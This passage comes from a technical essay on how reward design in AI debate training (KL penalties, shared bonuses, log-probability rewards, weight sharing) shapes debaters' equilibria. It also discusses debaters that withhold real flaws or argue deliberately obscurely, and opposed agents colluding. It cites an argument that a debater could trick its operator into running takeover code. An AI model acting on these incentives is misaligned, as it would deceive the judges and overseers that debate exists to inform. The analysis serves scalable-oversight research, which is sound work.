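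The convergence argument needs one adjustment. A debater who mixes two statements earns the average of their verdict payoffs, but the divergence of a mixture can be smaller than the average of the divergences. The average policies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ may therefore pay smaller penalties than the debaters paid on average during training. As a result, the earlier equality between total regret and the equilibrium gap becomes an inequality:

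$$\max_x w(x,\bar y)-\min_y w(\bar x,y)\;\le\;\rho_A+\rho_B .$$

The gap still closes as the regrets $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ go to zero.

Jacob and colleagues prove this result for an algorithm called piKL-hedge, in which each player's payoff includes only its own penalty and the two players can have different coefficients. The algorithm's total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. When both players use it in a one-round zero-sum game, their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. Jacob and colleagues left games with several moves to future work.

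### Several turns

Now suppose that A opens with a statement $o$ and B, the critic, replies after reading it. The critic's expected divergence is

$$D_B(x,y)=\sum_o x(o)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(y(\cdot\,|\,o)\,\|\,y_0(\cdot\,|\,o)\big).$$

A's policy $x$ appears in this formula because A decides which openings the critic must answer. In a longer debate, each turn's divergence is weighted by the probability of reaching that turn, which depends on both debaters' policies. The penalties are separable only in special cases, for example if a debater diverges equally far from the reference model whatever its opponent has said.

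Suppose an opener can choose between two openings, $o_1$ and $o_2$. For simplicity, each debater picks one option outright, and the opener's own penalty is the same for both openings. After $o_1$, the critic's best reply is one its reference model would give anyway, and the opener wins 60 per cent of the time. After $o_2$, the critic's usual reply would let the opener win 80 per cent of the time, but an unusual reply, 2 nats from the reference, cuts this to 50 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for the unusual reply is 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 it adds to the critic's chance of winning, so the critic uses it.

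| Opening | Opener's win probability | Critic's penalty | Opener's payoff, each bears its own penalty | Opener's payoff, critic's penalty credited to opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o_1$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $o_2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the critic's penalty lowers only the critic's payoff, the opener chooses $o_1$, which wins 10 percentage points more often than $o_2$. If the same amount is added to the opener's payoff, the opener chooses $o_2$. Adding it makes the payoffs zero-sum, but it also changes the opener's best choice, which a separable term could not do.

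With the openings and replies listed so far, the uncredited game still passes the separability test, but only if the critic's payoff is multiplied by 3. It fails if we add one more reply. Suppose that after $o_2$ the critic can also give a reply 1 nat from its reference that holds the opener to 70 per cent. The critic gains 0.1 from the judge and loses 0.1 to the KL penalty, so this reply is worth exactly as much to the critic as the usual one, but the opener does worse against it. No multiple of the critic's payoff can offset the opener's loss. A game with many replies passes only if their penalties and their effects on the verdict happen to be related in the way the test requires.

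The harm is small when the penalty is small. If the critic's replies never diverge from the reference model by more than $D$ nats, its penalty lies between 0 and $\beta D$. Centring this range on zero leaves a side payment of at most $\varepsilon = \beta D/2$ for one debater and none for the other. By the earlier argument for small side payments, the gap is then at most $2\varepsilon=\beta D$, measured in the game that keeps the verdict and the opener's own penalty. With $\beta=0.1$ and $D=2$, this bound is 0.2. With $D=20$ it is 2, which rules nothing out, but reducing $\beta$ to 0.001 would then lower it to 0.02. To judge the size of the problem, a developer therefore needs to know $\beta$ times the divergence, not just $\beta$.

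### Crediting the opponent's penalty

Several lines of research credit each player with the other's penalty, so that

$$u_A=v(x,y)-\beta D_A+\beta D_B,\qquad u_B=-u_A .$$

This game is zero-sum for any number of turns. Munos and colleagues use these payoffs to train a model whose responses people prefer to those of any competing policy. Each player writes one response to a prompt, so the penalties are separable and the credit does not change any best response. The formula for updating the network contains only the player's own penalty.

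In a game with several turns, the credit does affect play, as the choice between $o_1$ and $o_2$ shows. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) applies the credit move by move. Whenever a player acts, they lose $\beta$ times the log-ratio between their current and reference probabilities for the chosen move, and the opponent gains the same amount. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same in Markov games, where the players' choices at each step influence the situation they face next. The value of a choice then includes every later penalty, subtracting the player's own and adding the opponent's.

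In debate, an opener therefore earns credit for any statement that pushes the critic into unusual text, even if the statement does not help persuade the judge. An obscure or confusing opening might do this well. A developer who cares about the verdict may prefer the uncredited game with a small $\beta$, though this gives up an exact convergence guarantee.

Perolat and colleagues give a second method, which makes each penalty separable without crediting it to anyone. They divide a player's penalty at each point in the game by the probability that the opponent's choices and any chance events lead there, so that this probability cancels out of the expected penalty. If the opener uses $o_2$ only 1 per cent of the time, a critic whose reply strays 2 nats from the reference model incurs a penalty of 20 each time instead of 0.2. Its expected penalty is then 0.2, however rarely the opener uses $o_2$.

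The method does not suit debate well. The unusual reply gains the critic 0.3 only when $o_2$ comes up, so at that frequency it gains an average of 0.003 per debate. The critic would therefore not learn to answer rare openings, even very misleading ones. The method also divides by the probability of a speech, which is tiny, so the penalties would be enormous. Perolat and colleagues note that the credited version works better with methods that learn from sampled games, because it avoids this division.

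A third method leaves later penalties out of the calculation. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) call it "unnatural" that some earlier algorithms required each player to know the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the other's policy. Their algorithm adds an entropy term when it updates a policy at a given point in the game, but it estimates the value of later play from the original payoffs alone. An opener trained this way would value $o_2$ at 0.5 and choose $o_1$.

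Cai and colleagues prove that the players' latest policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game as the entropy term shrinks. For one-round games, their bound on the error falls roughly as $t^{-1/8}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. For Markov games, the rate is slightly slower and holds only if play reaches every situation from every other in a bounded expected time. Debate does not meet this condition, because a debater can avoid ever making the statements that lead to a given transcript. Without the condition, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker kind of convergence.

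### How the penalty moves the equilibrium

Even when the penalised game is exactly zero-sum, its equilibrium generally differs from that of the original debate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give the best response to a fixed opponent in closed form. If $Q(a)$ is the average payoff from choosing $a$, a debater's best response is

$$x(a)\;\propto\;x_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\beta\big).$$

The debater starts from the reference probabilities and shifts towards options that earn more, and it shifts further when $\beta$ is small. If the reference gives an option almost no probability, the trained policy will rarely use it unless the payoff is very large relative to $\beta$. In the example with two openings, suppose the opener's reference uses each half the time. Once its own penalty counts, the opener mixes the two openings, using $o_1$ about 73 per cent of the time without the credit and $o_2$ about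 73 per cent with it.

Now suppose that the reference model argues honestly 10 per cent of the time and that honest argument raises a debater's payoff from the verdict by 0.2, whatever its opponent does. The odds of honest argument in equilibrium are

$$\frac{h}{1-h}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Honest argument in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

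The judge scores honesty higher by the same margin in every row, and further training with the same penalty and reference would not change these figures. At $\beta=0.1$ the debater is dishonest more than half the time because arguing honestly more often would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward from the judge. A developer who saw only the 45 per cent honesty rate might wrongly conclude that the judge was at fault or that training had not finished. Retraining with a smaller $\beta$ would help to distinguish these explanations.

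The same calculation shows that the penalty can also protect against a bad judge. Suppose instead that the reference argues honestly 90 per cent of the time, but a flaw in the judge gives dishonest argument an advantage of 0.2. The percentages in the table are then the rates of dishonesty. The debater stays honest 86 per cent of the time with $\beta=0.5$, but only 14 per cent with $\beta=0.05$. A strong penalty therefore helps if the reference is more trustworthy than the judge and hurts if it is less so.

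Economists call an equilibrium of this kind a quantal response equilibrium. In the standard version, players choose better options more often, but not always the best one. This version corresponds to a reference that gives every option the same probability. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that an algorithm with a fixed uniform reference and a positive penalty converges to a quantal response equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. An opponent who knows the resulting strategy can therefore still exploit it, no matter how long training lasts.

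Jacob and colleagues prove that a player can gain at most $\beta \ln(1/p)$ by deviating in the original game, where $p$ is the reference probability of the player's rarest option. If that probability is 10 per cent and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 0.23. In the honesty example, a debater who switched from 45 per cent honesty to complete honesty would gain 0.11 from the verdict. The bound is too large to be useful for whole speeches, because the rarest speech has a tiny probability. Their proof also supports a more useful bound, which is $\beta$ times the divergence between the reference and the strategy the player would switch to. Play is therefore close to an equilibrium of the original debate if every strategy that would win noticeably more often is reasonably close to the reference.

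### A unique equilibrium and steadier convergence

The penalty causes this shift, but it also makes the equilibrium unique and easier to reach. A debate without a penalty may have many equilibria, but the penalised zero-sum game $w$ has only one, because each player's penalty rises more steeply the further its policy moves from the reference. Two different policies cannot both be best responses to the same opponent, since a mixture of them would get the average of their verdicts with less than the average of their penalties. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes uniqueness in the one-response game of Munos and colleagues to the same curvature, and Perolat and colleagues prove uniqueness for their penalised games with several turns.

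The penalty also helps when theorems describe average play but developers deploy the latest checkpoint. Perolat and colleagues study a standard family of no-regret learning rules in continuous time. If the equilibrium requires players to randomise over all their options, the policies keep returning close to where they started when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty makes them converge exponentially fast to the penalised equilibrium.

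For the credited version, however, the speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability with which the opponent's play leads to any point in the game. In a poker game with a few hundred positions, that probability may be manageable. In a debate with speeches of hundreds of tokens, it is close to zero, so the theorem's guaranteed progress in any realistic amount of training is almost zero too. Training may well converge faster in practice than the proof guarantees.

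Munos and colleagues prove a rate for the latest policy in their one-response game. After $T$ rounds of their algorithm, Nash-MD, the divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most

$$\frac{8}{\beta^2\,(T+1)} .$$

Getting within 0.01 nats takes about 80,000 rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and about 320,000 at $\beta=0.05$. A weaker penalty brings the equilibrium closer to that of the original game but makes it slower to reach. The theorem assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which a neural network only approximates.

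Munos and colleagues applied a version of the method to language models that summarise text, training each model against a blend of itself and the reference. They compared a model trained against a blend of seven parts itself to one part reference with a model trained by pure self-play, and a larger language model preferred the first model's summaries 59 per cent of the time. They present this as an illustration of the method and did not tune the training settings for each algorithm.

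Other results support this. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that converges to quantal response equilibria at a linear rate, even in games with several turns. A linear rate means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. Chen, Zhang and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of recorded games. With the penalty, the error is inversely proportional to the number of games, whereas in earlier analyses it was inversely proportional to the square root of that number. A hundred times more data would therefore cut the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

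A developer can recover the original equilibrium by reducing $\beta$ during training. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) proves that this works for Markov games with an entropy term, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. Perolat and colleagues tried a similar schedule with a neural network on Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. After they lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.05, the two players could gain a total of 0.10 by deviating, compared with 0.12 for the best result of an earlier method. They warn that training can diverge if $\beta$ becomes too small.

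Another way is to keep $\beta$ fixed and move the reference. Perolat and colleagues solve the penalised game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and repeat. They prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium of that game uses all the available options, and conjecture that it also converges in other cases. In the honesty example with $\beta=0.1$, three rounds raise honest argument from 10 per cent to 45, 86 and then 98 per cent. If the judge rewards dishonesty instead, the same procedure raises dishonesty just as quickly, because after the first update the penalty no longer keeps the debater close to the original model.

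## Bonuses and penalties that both debaters can receive

Developers can also base rewards on things other than the verdict and closeness to a reference model. They might reward helpful speeches, penalize long ones, or reward both debaters when a debate goes well. The effect on the game depends on who can influence the bonus or penalty. Scoring a debater's own speech often leaves the two sides in competition, but scoring the whole transcript or its outcome can give them a shared interest. The formula that converts the judge's verdict into a reward can also create a shared interest, even without a bonus.

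### Scores on a debater's own speech

In an early debate-training run, Anthropic included a preference-model score, which predicts how much people will like a text. Like a KL penalty, this score is separable if each debater writes a single speech without seeing the other's and the model scores each speech separately.

When one speech answers another, the opponent can influence the answer's score, and this is also a problem for length penalties. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) penalize critiques and rebuttals in proportion to the number of words over a limit. Suppose the penalty is 0.002 per word, and fully refuting some mistake would put the critic 100 words over the limit and raise its chance of winning by 0.15. The penalty would be 0.2, which is more than the gain, so the critic would leave the refutation out. An opener can therefore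 gain by making mistakes that take many words to explain.

A strict cut-off at the same length would give the opener the same advantage while keeping the payoffs constant-sum. The harm in this example comes from restricting the critic, and it would not show up in the sum of the payoffs.

A format penalty is not separable if it replaces the verdict reward instead of adding to it. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, a debater whose hidden reasoning is not in a valid format receives −1 in place of its whole reward. The debater therefore loses 1.9 if the judge would have awarded it 0.9, but only 1.1 if the award would have been 0.1. In general, A loses $1+r$, where $r$ is the reward the judge would have given A, which depends on B.

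To apply the separability test, compare a valid and an invalid version of A's speech against two strategies of B, $y$ and $y'$. If the formatting does not affect the verdict and B keeps its usual reward, then

$$S(\text{valid},y)+S(\text{invalid},y')-S(\text{valid},y')-S(\text{invalid},y)=r(y)-r(y').$$

The scaling factor $\gamma$ has dropped out, so no rescaling of B's payoff makes the game pass the test. A debater that expects to lose has less reason to format carefully. This effect is small when failures are rare. After subtracting a fixed penalty of 1.5 per failure, the remaining part of the penalty varies with the verdict. If neither debater fails in more than 1 per cent of debates, this part averages at most 0.005 per debater. By the bound for small side payments, it moves the debaters at most 2 percentage points from equilibrium.

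The developer could instead treat a format failure as a forfeit, giving 0 to the debater that failed and 1 to its opponent. That keeps the sum of the rewards at 1, but it barely deters format failures by a debater that was going to lose anyway.

### Rewards for the debate as a whole

Now suppose both debaters receive the same payment $c(x,y)$, based on the whole transcript:

$$u_A=r+c,\qquad u_B=1-r+c,\qquad u_A+u_B=1+2c.$$

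If $c$ is the sum of one term for A's behaviour and one for B's, it is still separable. This is true of a score for constructive discussion that falls by a fixed amount for each debater who attacks, but not of an all-or-nothing score. Suppose both debaters earn a bonus of 0.2 if neither attacks, and attacking an opponent who doesn't attack shifts 0.1 of win probability to the attacker. The payoffs below are relative to an even chance of winning, with A's listed first.

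| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **A attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

A earns more by doing the same as B, whether B holds back or attacks. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria. In the earlier polite-or-rebut game, each debater had one best option whatever its opponent did. Here, two debaters that begin by holding back have no reason to start attacking, even if they cannot remember earlier debates or make agreements.

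A shared reward for a correct verdict sounds as if it should unite the debaters, but often it does not. Suppose A defends the true answer, B defends a false one, and both receive an extra $\lambda$ if the judge chooses correctly. Since the judge is correct exactly when A wins,

$$u_A=(1+\lambda)\,r,\qquad u_B=1-(1-\lambda)\,r.$$

As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, B still gets more reward when $r$ is lower, so the game remains strictly competitive. With $\lambda=0.5$, winning instead of losing is worth 1.5 to the honest debater and 0.5 to B, the dishonest one. The bonus changes how much each debater gains by winning, which may affect how fast each side learns, but it doesn't change the equilibrium. If $\lambda$ exceeds 1, B gets more reward by losing than by winning.

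The debaters can share an interest more easily when the critic does not have to oppose the proposed answer. If the proposer earns $r$ for persuading the judge to accept its answer and the critic earns 1 when the judge's verdict is correct, both are rewarded for acceptance when the answer is right, but their rewards conflict when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on this reward, with a proposer that did not learn. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded for that directly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or that the judge may have been too hard to sway. Computing the critic's reward also requires the true answers, which a developer will not have for the questions that debate is meant to help with.

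### Penalties for an inconclusive debate

Kovařík argued in 2020 that fully adversarial rewards are critical if people use debate to check whether an AI's answers are safe. He saw the second debater's role as exposing flaws that a human would miss. Penalising both sides when a discussion is inconclusive, or rewarding both when both propose good solutions, might improve a discussion between people but would probably undermine that role. Any such change makes a debater weigh exposing a flaw against keeping the two sides' combined reward high.

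In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debaters start at even odds, and the debater wins 55 per cent of the time if the judge is not confused. Exposing the flaw then yields $0.9\times0.55=0.495$, plus one tenth of whatever the debater receives when the judge is confused.

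| Debater's choice and rule for a confused judge | Debater who found the flaw | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Exposes it; confusion is a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| Exposes it; both lose | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
| Exposes it; the debater who raised the flaw loses | 0.495 | 0.505 | 1 |

The debater should expose the flaw if confusing the judge counts as a draw, but stay silent if it counts as a loss for both debaters. The threshold is low, since exposing the flaw is better whenever a confused judge is worth more than 0.05 to the debater.

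The last row, which is not part of Kovařík's example, shows that a constant sum alone does not solve the problem. In that row, a debater who raised an objection would take the whole loss from any confusion, so it still keeps quiet even though the payoffs always add up to 1. Its choice here depends on how much it loses if its explanation fails.

A penalty for confusion can discourage deliberate obscurity. A debater with a false answer might win only 20 per cent of the time, but be able to confuse the judge in half of its debates. If confusion counts as a draw, this tactic raises the debater's payoff from 0.2 to 0.35. If both debaters lose, it lowers the payoff to 0.1. But the same penalty also discourages difficult but honest objections, so a developer choosing between the rules needs to know whether such objections are more common than deliberate obscurity.

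Some readers replied that opposed rewards do not guarantee opposed goals. Two trained agents might learn different goals that both coincided with winning during training. For example, one agent's goal might be for a person to press a button, and the other's might be for current to flow through a wire. They could then cooperate on a plan that achieves both. Even agents with opposed goals can accept the same gamble if their beliefs differ, because each expects to win. Kovařík answered that he had assumed the debaters were copies of one model, which removes most differences in belief. He also considered the danger that an agent seizes control of its reward to be a separate problem, since it arises with a single agent too.

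Michael Cohen argued in *The “AI Debate” Debate* that each debater has an incentive to trick the human operator into running code that takes over and settles the debate in that debater's favour. An opponent may make this harder, but Cohen was little reassured by that if both debaters are pushing the operator in dangerous directions. He proposed isolating the human moderator and ending the debate before the moderator leaves, so that no later event can affect who wins.

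### The case for letting both debaters win

Under a constant-sum reward, a critic gains by attacking correct answers as well as wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered, but still rewarded it with $1-r$. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and had learned to nitpick like a critic instructed to argue against every solution.

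In a post from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako object to assigning sides because this trains models to argue for wrong positions. In their experiments, debaters choose their own positions, and the judge can declare that both win or both lose. On coding problems that both debaters had answered incorrectly, the judge correctly declared that both lost in only 11 per cent of debates, compared with 62 per cent when the models argued for their answers without interacting. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They did not train the debaters, but training on those verdicts would often have rewarded wrong answers.

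Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replaced two proposers with a single proposer and a critic that can agree or disagree. The earlier design had failed because the judge graded each proposer only on its own answer, so their payoffs were separable and neither had a reason to engage with the other. With the critic, judges distinguished right from wrong answers better in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because they endorsed fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers and seldom invented objections.

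When the team presented this work on a forum, a commenter with experience of earlier debate experiments questioned whether it was adversarial debate. The commenter thought that it resembled a grader with extra prompting steps and that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case. The team agreed that their critic was collaborative and said they wanted to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rewards. They also described a mixed scheme in which one debater gains and the other loses if they disagree, both lose if they agree and are wrong, and neither receives anything if they agree and are right.

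Much depends on who decides that both are wrong. Suppose every gain or loss is 1 and the judge decides. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge rejects the answer if the critic objects, and $s$ the probability that the judge rejects it even though the critic agrees. The critic earns $2q-1$ on average by objecting and $-s$ by agreeing, so it objects only if

$$q>\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

A constant-sum critic, rewarded with $1-r$, objects whenever $q>s$. It would therefore object if doing so raised the chance of rejection from $s=10$ to $q=30$ per cent. Under the mixed scheme, the critic would agree instead, because objecting yields −0.4 and agreeing yields −0.1. Agreeing avoids a spurious objection if the answer is right, but it hides a real flaw if the answer is wrong. Once the debaters agree, both also score higher if the judge accepts the answer.

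The scheme works much better if agreements are checked against known answers. A critic that recognises a wrong answer then loses 1 for certain by agreeing, so it should object even if it has only a slim chance of persuading the judge. If the answer is right, agreeing carries no penalty, and the critic should object only if it would win more than half the time.

It is unclear how much an adversarial reward improves the critic in practice. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many solutions and critiques and selected among them instead of training. The proposer's side picked solutions that raised the judge's probability that the solution was correct, and the critic's side picked critiques that lowered it, so the game was constant-sum. Adding a critique often made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most damaging of several critiques made almost no further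 difference. The experiment used only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit.

Kenton and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. In their preliminary training runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and they conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Runs that allowed draws also did no better. Neither team compared an adversarial reward with a mixed one, so the case for mixed rewards remains untested in training.

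### Turning a verdict into a reward

Suppose the judge gives probability $p$ to A and $1-p$ to B. The developer could reward each debater with its probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the log-odds, which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for A and the negative of this for B. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried all three in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters' total reward depends on the verdict only when the developer uses the logarithm of the probability.

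| Judge's probability for A | Total, probability | Total, log-odds | Total, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −2.41 |
| 99% | 1 | 0 | −4.62 |

With log-probability rewards, the debaters' total reward is highest when the judge is undecided. Each debater still prefers a higher probability for its own side, so the two disagree about which of any two certain outcomes is better. They can agree when the outcome is uncertain. If the judge is certain to end at 50 per cent, each debater receives −0.69, but if the judge is equally likely to end at 10 or 90 per cent, each receives −1.20 on average. Both therefore prefer the undecided judge, even though each side's average probability is 50 per cent in both cases.

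This can suppress useful arguments in the same way as a penalty for inconclusive debates. Suppose a debater at 50 per cent has an argument that will move the judge to 90 per cent with probability 0.6 and to 10 per cent with probability 0.4. The argument raises the debater's average probability to 58 per cent and also raises its average log-odds, but it lowers the average log-probability from −0.69 to −0.98. A debater with this reward therefore withholds the argument, which also benefits its opponent.

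Probability and log-odds rewards both keep the sum of the debaters' rewards constant, but they define different games. Moving the judge from 90 to 99 per cent adds 0.09 to a probability reward and 2.40 to a log-odds reward, while moving the judge from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.10 and 0.41. A debater rewarded in log-odds therefore has a much stronger incentive to make a confident judge nearly certain, and might risk a safe lead to do so. If it holds the judge at 90 per cent and can try a tactic that leads to 99 per cent four times in five and 50 per cent otherwise, it should take the gamble. With probability rewards, it should decline, because its average would fall to 89.2 per cent.

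Logarithms also cause trouble when the developer estimates $p$ from a few votes. With either logarithmic reward, a unanimous vote would give the loser minus infinity unless the developer set a limit, and limiting log-probabilities would not restore the constant sum. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge for eight votes and reward each debater with its share, so a 6–2 verdict yields 0.75 and 0.25, and the rewards always sum to 1.

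### Scoring the two sides separately

Even with probability rewards, the two debaters' rewards can add up to slightly more or less than 1 if the developer asks the judge about each side in a separate call. This does no harm on average if both calls ask who won and differ only by chance, because the expected rewards still add up to 1. The role-by-role training of Kenton and colleagues is harmless for a similar reason. They update the proposer and the critic on separately generated debates, so the rewards in a batch need not balance, but the rule that sets the rewards is still constant-sum.

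The leak appears when the judge's two calls use different questions, such as whether A was convincing and whether B was convincing. Both debaters might then raise their scores by sounding more confident. If the scores are $p_A$ and $p_B$, A's reward is $r+s$ and B's is $1-r+s$, where $r=(p_A+1-p_B)/2$ is the constant-sum verdict and $s=(p_A+p_B-1)/2$ is a shared term. If the scores always add up to between 0.96 and 1.04, the shared term stays between −0.02 and 0.02, and the debaters' average play stays within 8 percentage points of equilibrium in the constant-sum part.

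The developer can keep the total reward fixed at 1 by giving A $r$ and B $1-r$. This correction matters more when the two scores can vary independently. If a judge marks each answer right or wrong separately, the total ranges from 0 to 2, and a judge that rarely marks both wrong will often give a total above 1.

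## One network playing both debaters

Kenton and colleagues use a single network for both debaters, which proposes a solution under one prompt and criticises it under another. They note that separate weights would double the memory the debaters need. The payoffs are still $r$ and $1-r$, but every update to the shared weights changes both debaters, so they can't choose their strategies independently, and the minimax theorem assumes that they can.

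### What a shared network can represent

*Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes weight sharing as an added constraint on the players' joint policies, $\theta_A=\theta_B$, where $\theta$ is a network's weights. How much this constraint rules out depends on whether the network's input identifies the role it is playing. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one policy can match every agent's own optimal policy if each agent's input includes a label identifying the agent. With these labels, no two agents ever have the same input, so the policy can act differently for each one. A debater's prompt provides such a label, so in principle one network can play any pair of strategies.

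If the rules treat both debaters identically, they can reach an equilibrium without labels to tell them apart. Any strategy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other, and because optimal strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, both debaters can play the same one. But a proposer and a critic need to behave differently because they have different jobs.

A real network may still struggle to learn two different roles. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that in a small network, a role label only shifts the values in the first hidden layer, and the agents share everything after that. In a language model, by contrast, a role prompt can affect the computation at every layer, but both roles still use the same weights. Kenton and colleagues list interference between the roles as a possible drawback of their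 design. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player value to keep training stable, which could be a sign of interference, but an opponent that keeps changing could also have made the cut necessary.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose Alice's strategy is a number $x$, Bob's is a number $y$, and their payoffs are

$$u_A=-\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(y+1)^2,\qquad u_B=-u_A .$$

Alice's best choice is $x=1$ whatever Bob does, and Bob's is $y=-1$ whatever Alice does. Two separate networks would settle at these values, where each debater earns 0.

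Now let a single parameter $\theta$ serve as both $x$ and $y$. Alice's side of the training moves $\theta$ in proportion to $1-\theta$, the slope of her payoff in $x$. Bob's side moves it in proportion to $-1-\theta$. These add up to $-2\theta$, so $\theta$ settles at 0. Each debater again earns 0, but Alice could gain ½ by moving alone to 1, and Bob could gain ½ by moving alone to −1. The equilibrium gap is therefore 1, and further training won't reduce it. The convergence results don't apply here because they require no-regret learners, and each debater has a regret of ½ in every round.

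A developer could not detect the problem from the scores, because both debaters earn 0 with or without weight sharing. Comparing checkpoints of the shared network, as Kenton and colleagues do in a cross-play test, would not help either, since all the late checkpoints are at 0. The developer could instead freeze the network in one role and train a separate copy in the other. If the copy soon won much more often, the shared network had not reached an equilibrium, either because of the sharing or because it needed more training.

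Prompted language models fall between full sharing and full separation. Let $x=c+d$ and $y=c-d$, where $c$ is common to both roles and $d$ is the difference that the prompts make. Training then takes $c$ to 0 and $d$ to 1, which is the true equilibrium. If the network cannot represent $d$ above 0.5, the debaters stop at 0.5 and −0.5, where each could gain 0.125 by changing its own value while the other's stays fixed.

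Interference can occur even when the network can represent any $d$. Suppose $d$ learns only a tenth as fast as $c$. An update for Alice that moves her strategy by 1.1 units then moves Bob's by 0.9 units in the same direction. The network still reaches the equilibrium, but more slowly, and until then each role's updates undo some of the other's progress.

### Own reward and total reward

In this example, each debater's payoff affected $\theta$ only through that debater's own play. For a language model, the equivalent is to credit each statement with the reward of the debater who made it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, train one network to play both sides of two-player zero-sum games in this way. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two rewards and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the network gives to statement $a$, the average update is proportional to

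$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_A\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{A's turns}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\;+\;R_B\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{B's turns}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\Big].$$

Each term makes a statement more likely in proportion to the reward that its speaker received. It would be easy to write code that credits every statement with the total reward instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R_A+R_B)\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{all turns}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\Big].$$

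In a constant-sum game, the total-reward update does not change the network on average. It reinforces every statement equally, whoever won, and these effects cancel because the probabilities of all possible statements must add up to 1. In the one-parameter example, Alice earns $2\theta$ and Bob earns $-2\theta$, so the total is 0 for every value of $\theta$, and $\theta$ does not change.

When the total reward varies, own-reward and total-reward updates can push the network in opposite directions. In the polite-or-rebut game with $g=1.5$, a debater who switches from rebuttal to politeness lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises its opponent's by 1.5. Own-reward updates therefore push the network toward rebuttal, while total-reward updates push it toward politeness. Sharing weights is not enough by itself to make the debaters cooperate.

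Training could teach the network to be polite even if it only partly mixes up the two debaters' rewards. If it credits each debater with its own reward plus a fraction $\alpha$ of its opponent's, politeness changes the credited reward by $-0.5+1.5\alpha$, which is positive when $\alpha$ exceeds one third.

### How total reward gets into training

This can happen when a developer reuses software designed for teams. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperative systems in which a whole exchange between agents earns a single reward. Training converts this reward into an advantage, which measures how far it lies above or below a baseline, and applies the same advantage to every agent's outputs. This makes sense for a team solving a maths problem. If a developer used the same code for debate and added the two debaters' rewards together, the rewards for winning and losing would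 cancel out, and the network would learn only from the bonuses and penalties.

Choosing among checkpoints can have a similar effect, even if every update uses each debater's own reward. Suppose a developer saves several versions of the network and keeps the one with the highest mean reward across both roles. In a constant-sum debate, every version averages ½, so the choice is arbitrary. In the polite-or-rebut game, a version that is always polite averages 1 and a version that always rebuts averages 0. The developer would keep the polite version, although the updates pushed the network toward rebuttal. Using mean reward to choose a learning rate or a prompt can have the same effect. To avoid this, developers can compare how well versions do in each role against a common set of opponents.

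Pooling the two roles' rewards to calculate a baseline has a different effect. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, describe a simple extension of a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), that does this. It puts both players' results into one group and subtracts the group's mean from each reward. If the group contains a single debate, A's advantage is

$$R_A-\frac{R_A+R_B}{2}=\frac{R_A-R_B}{2}.$$

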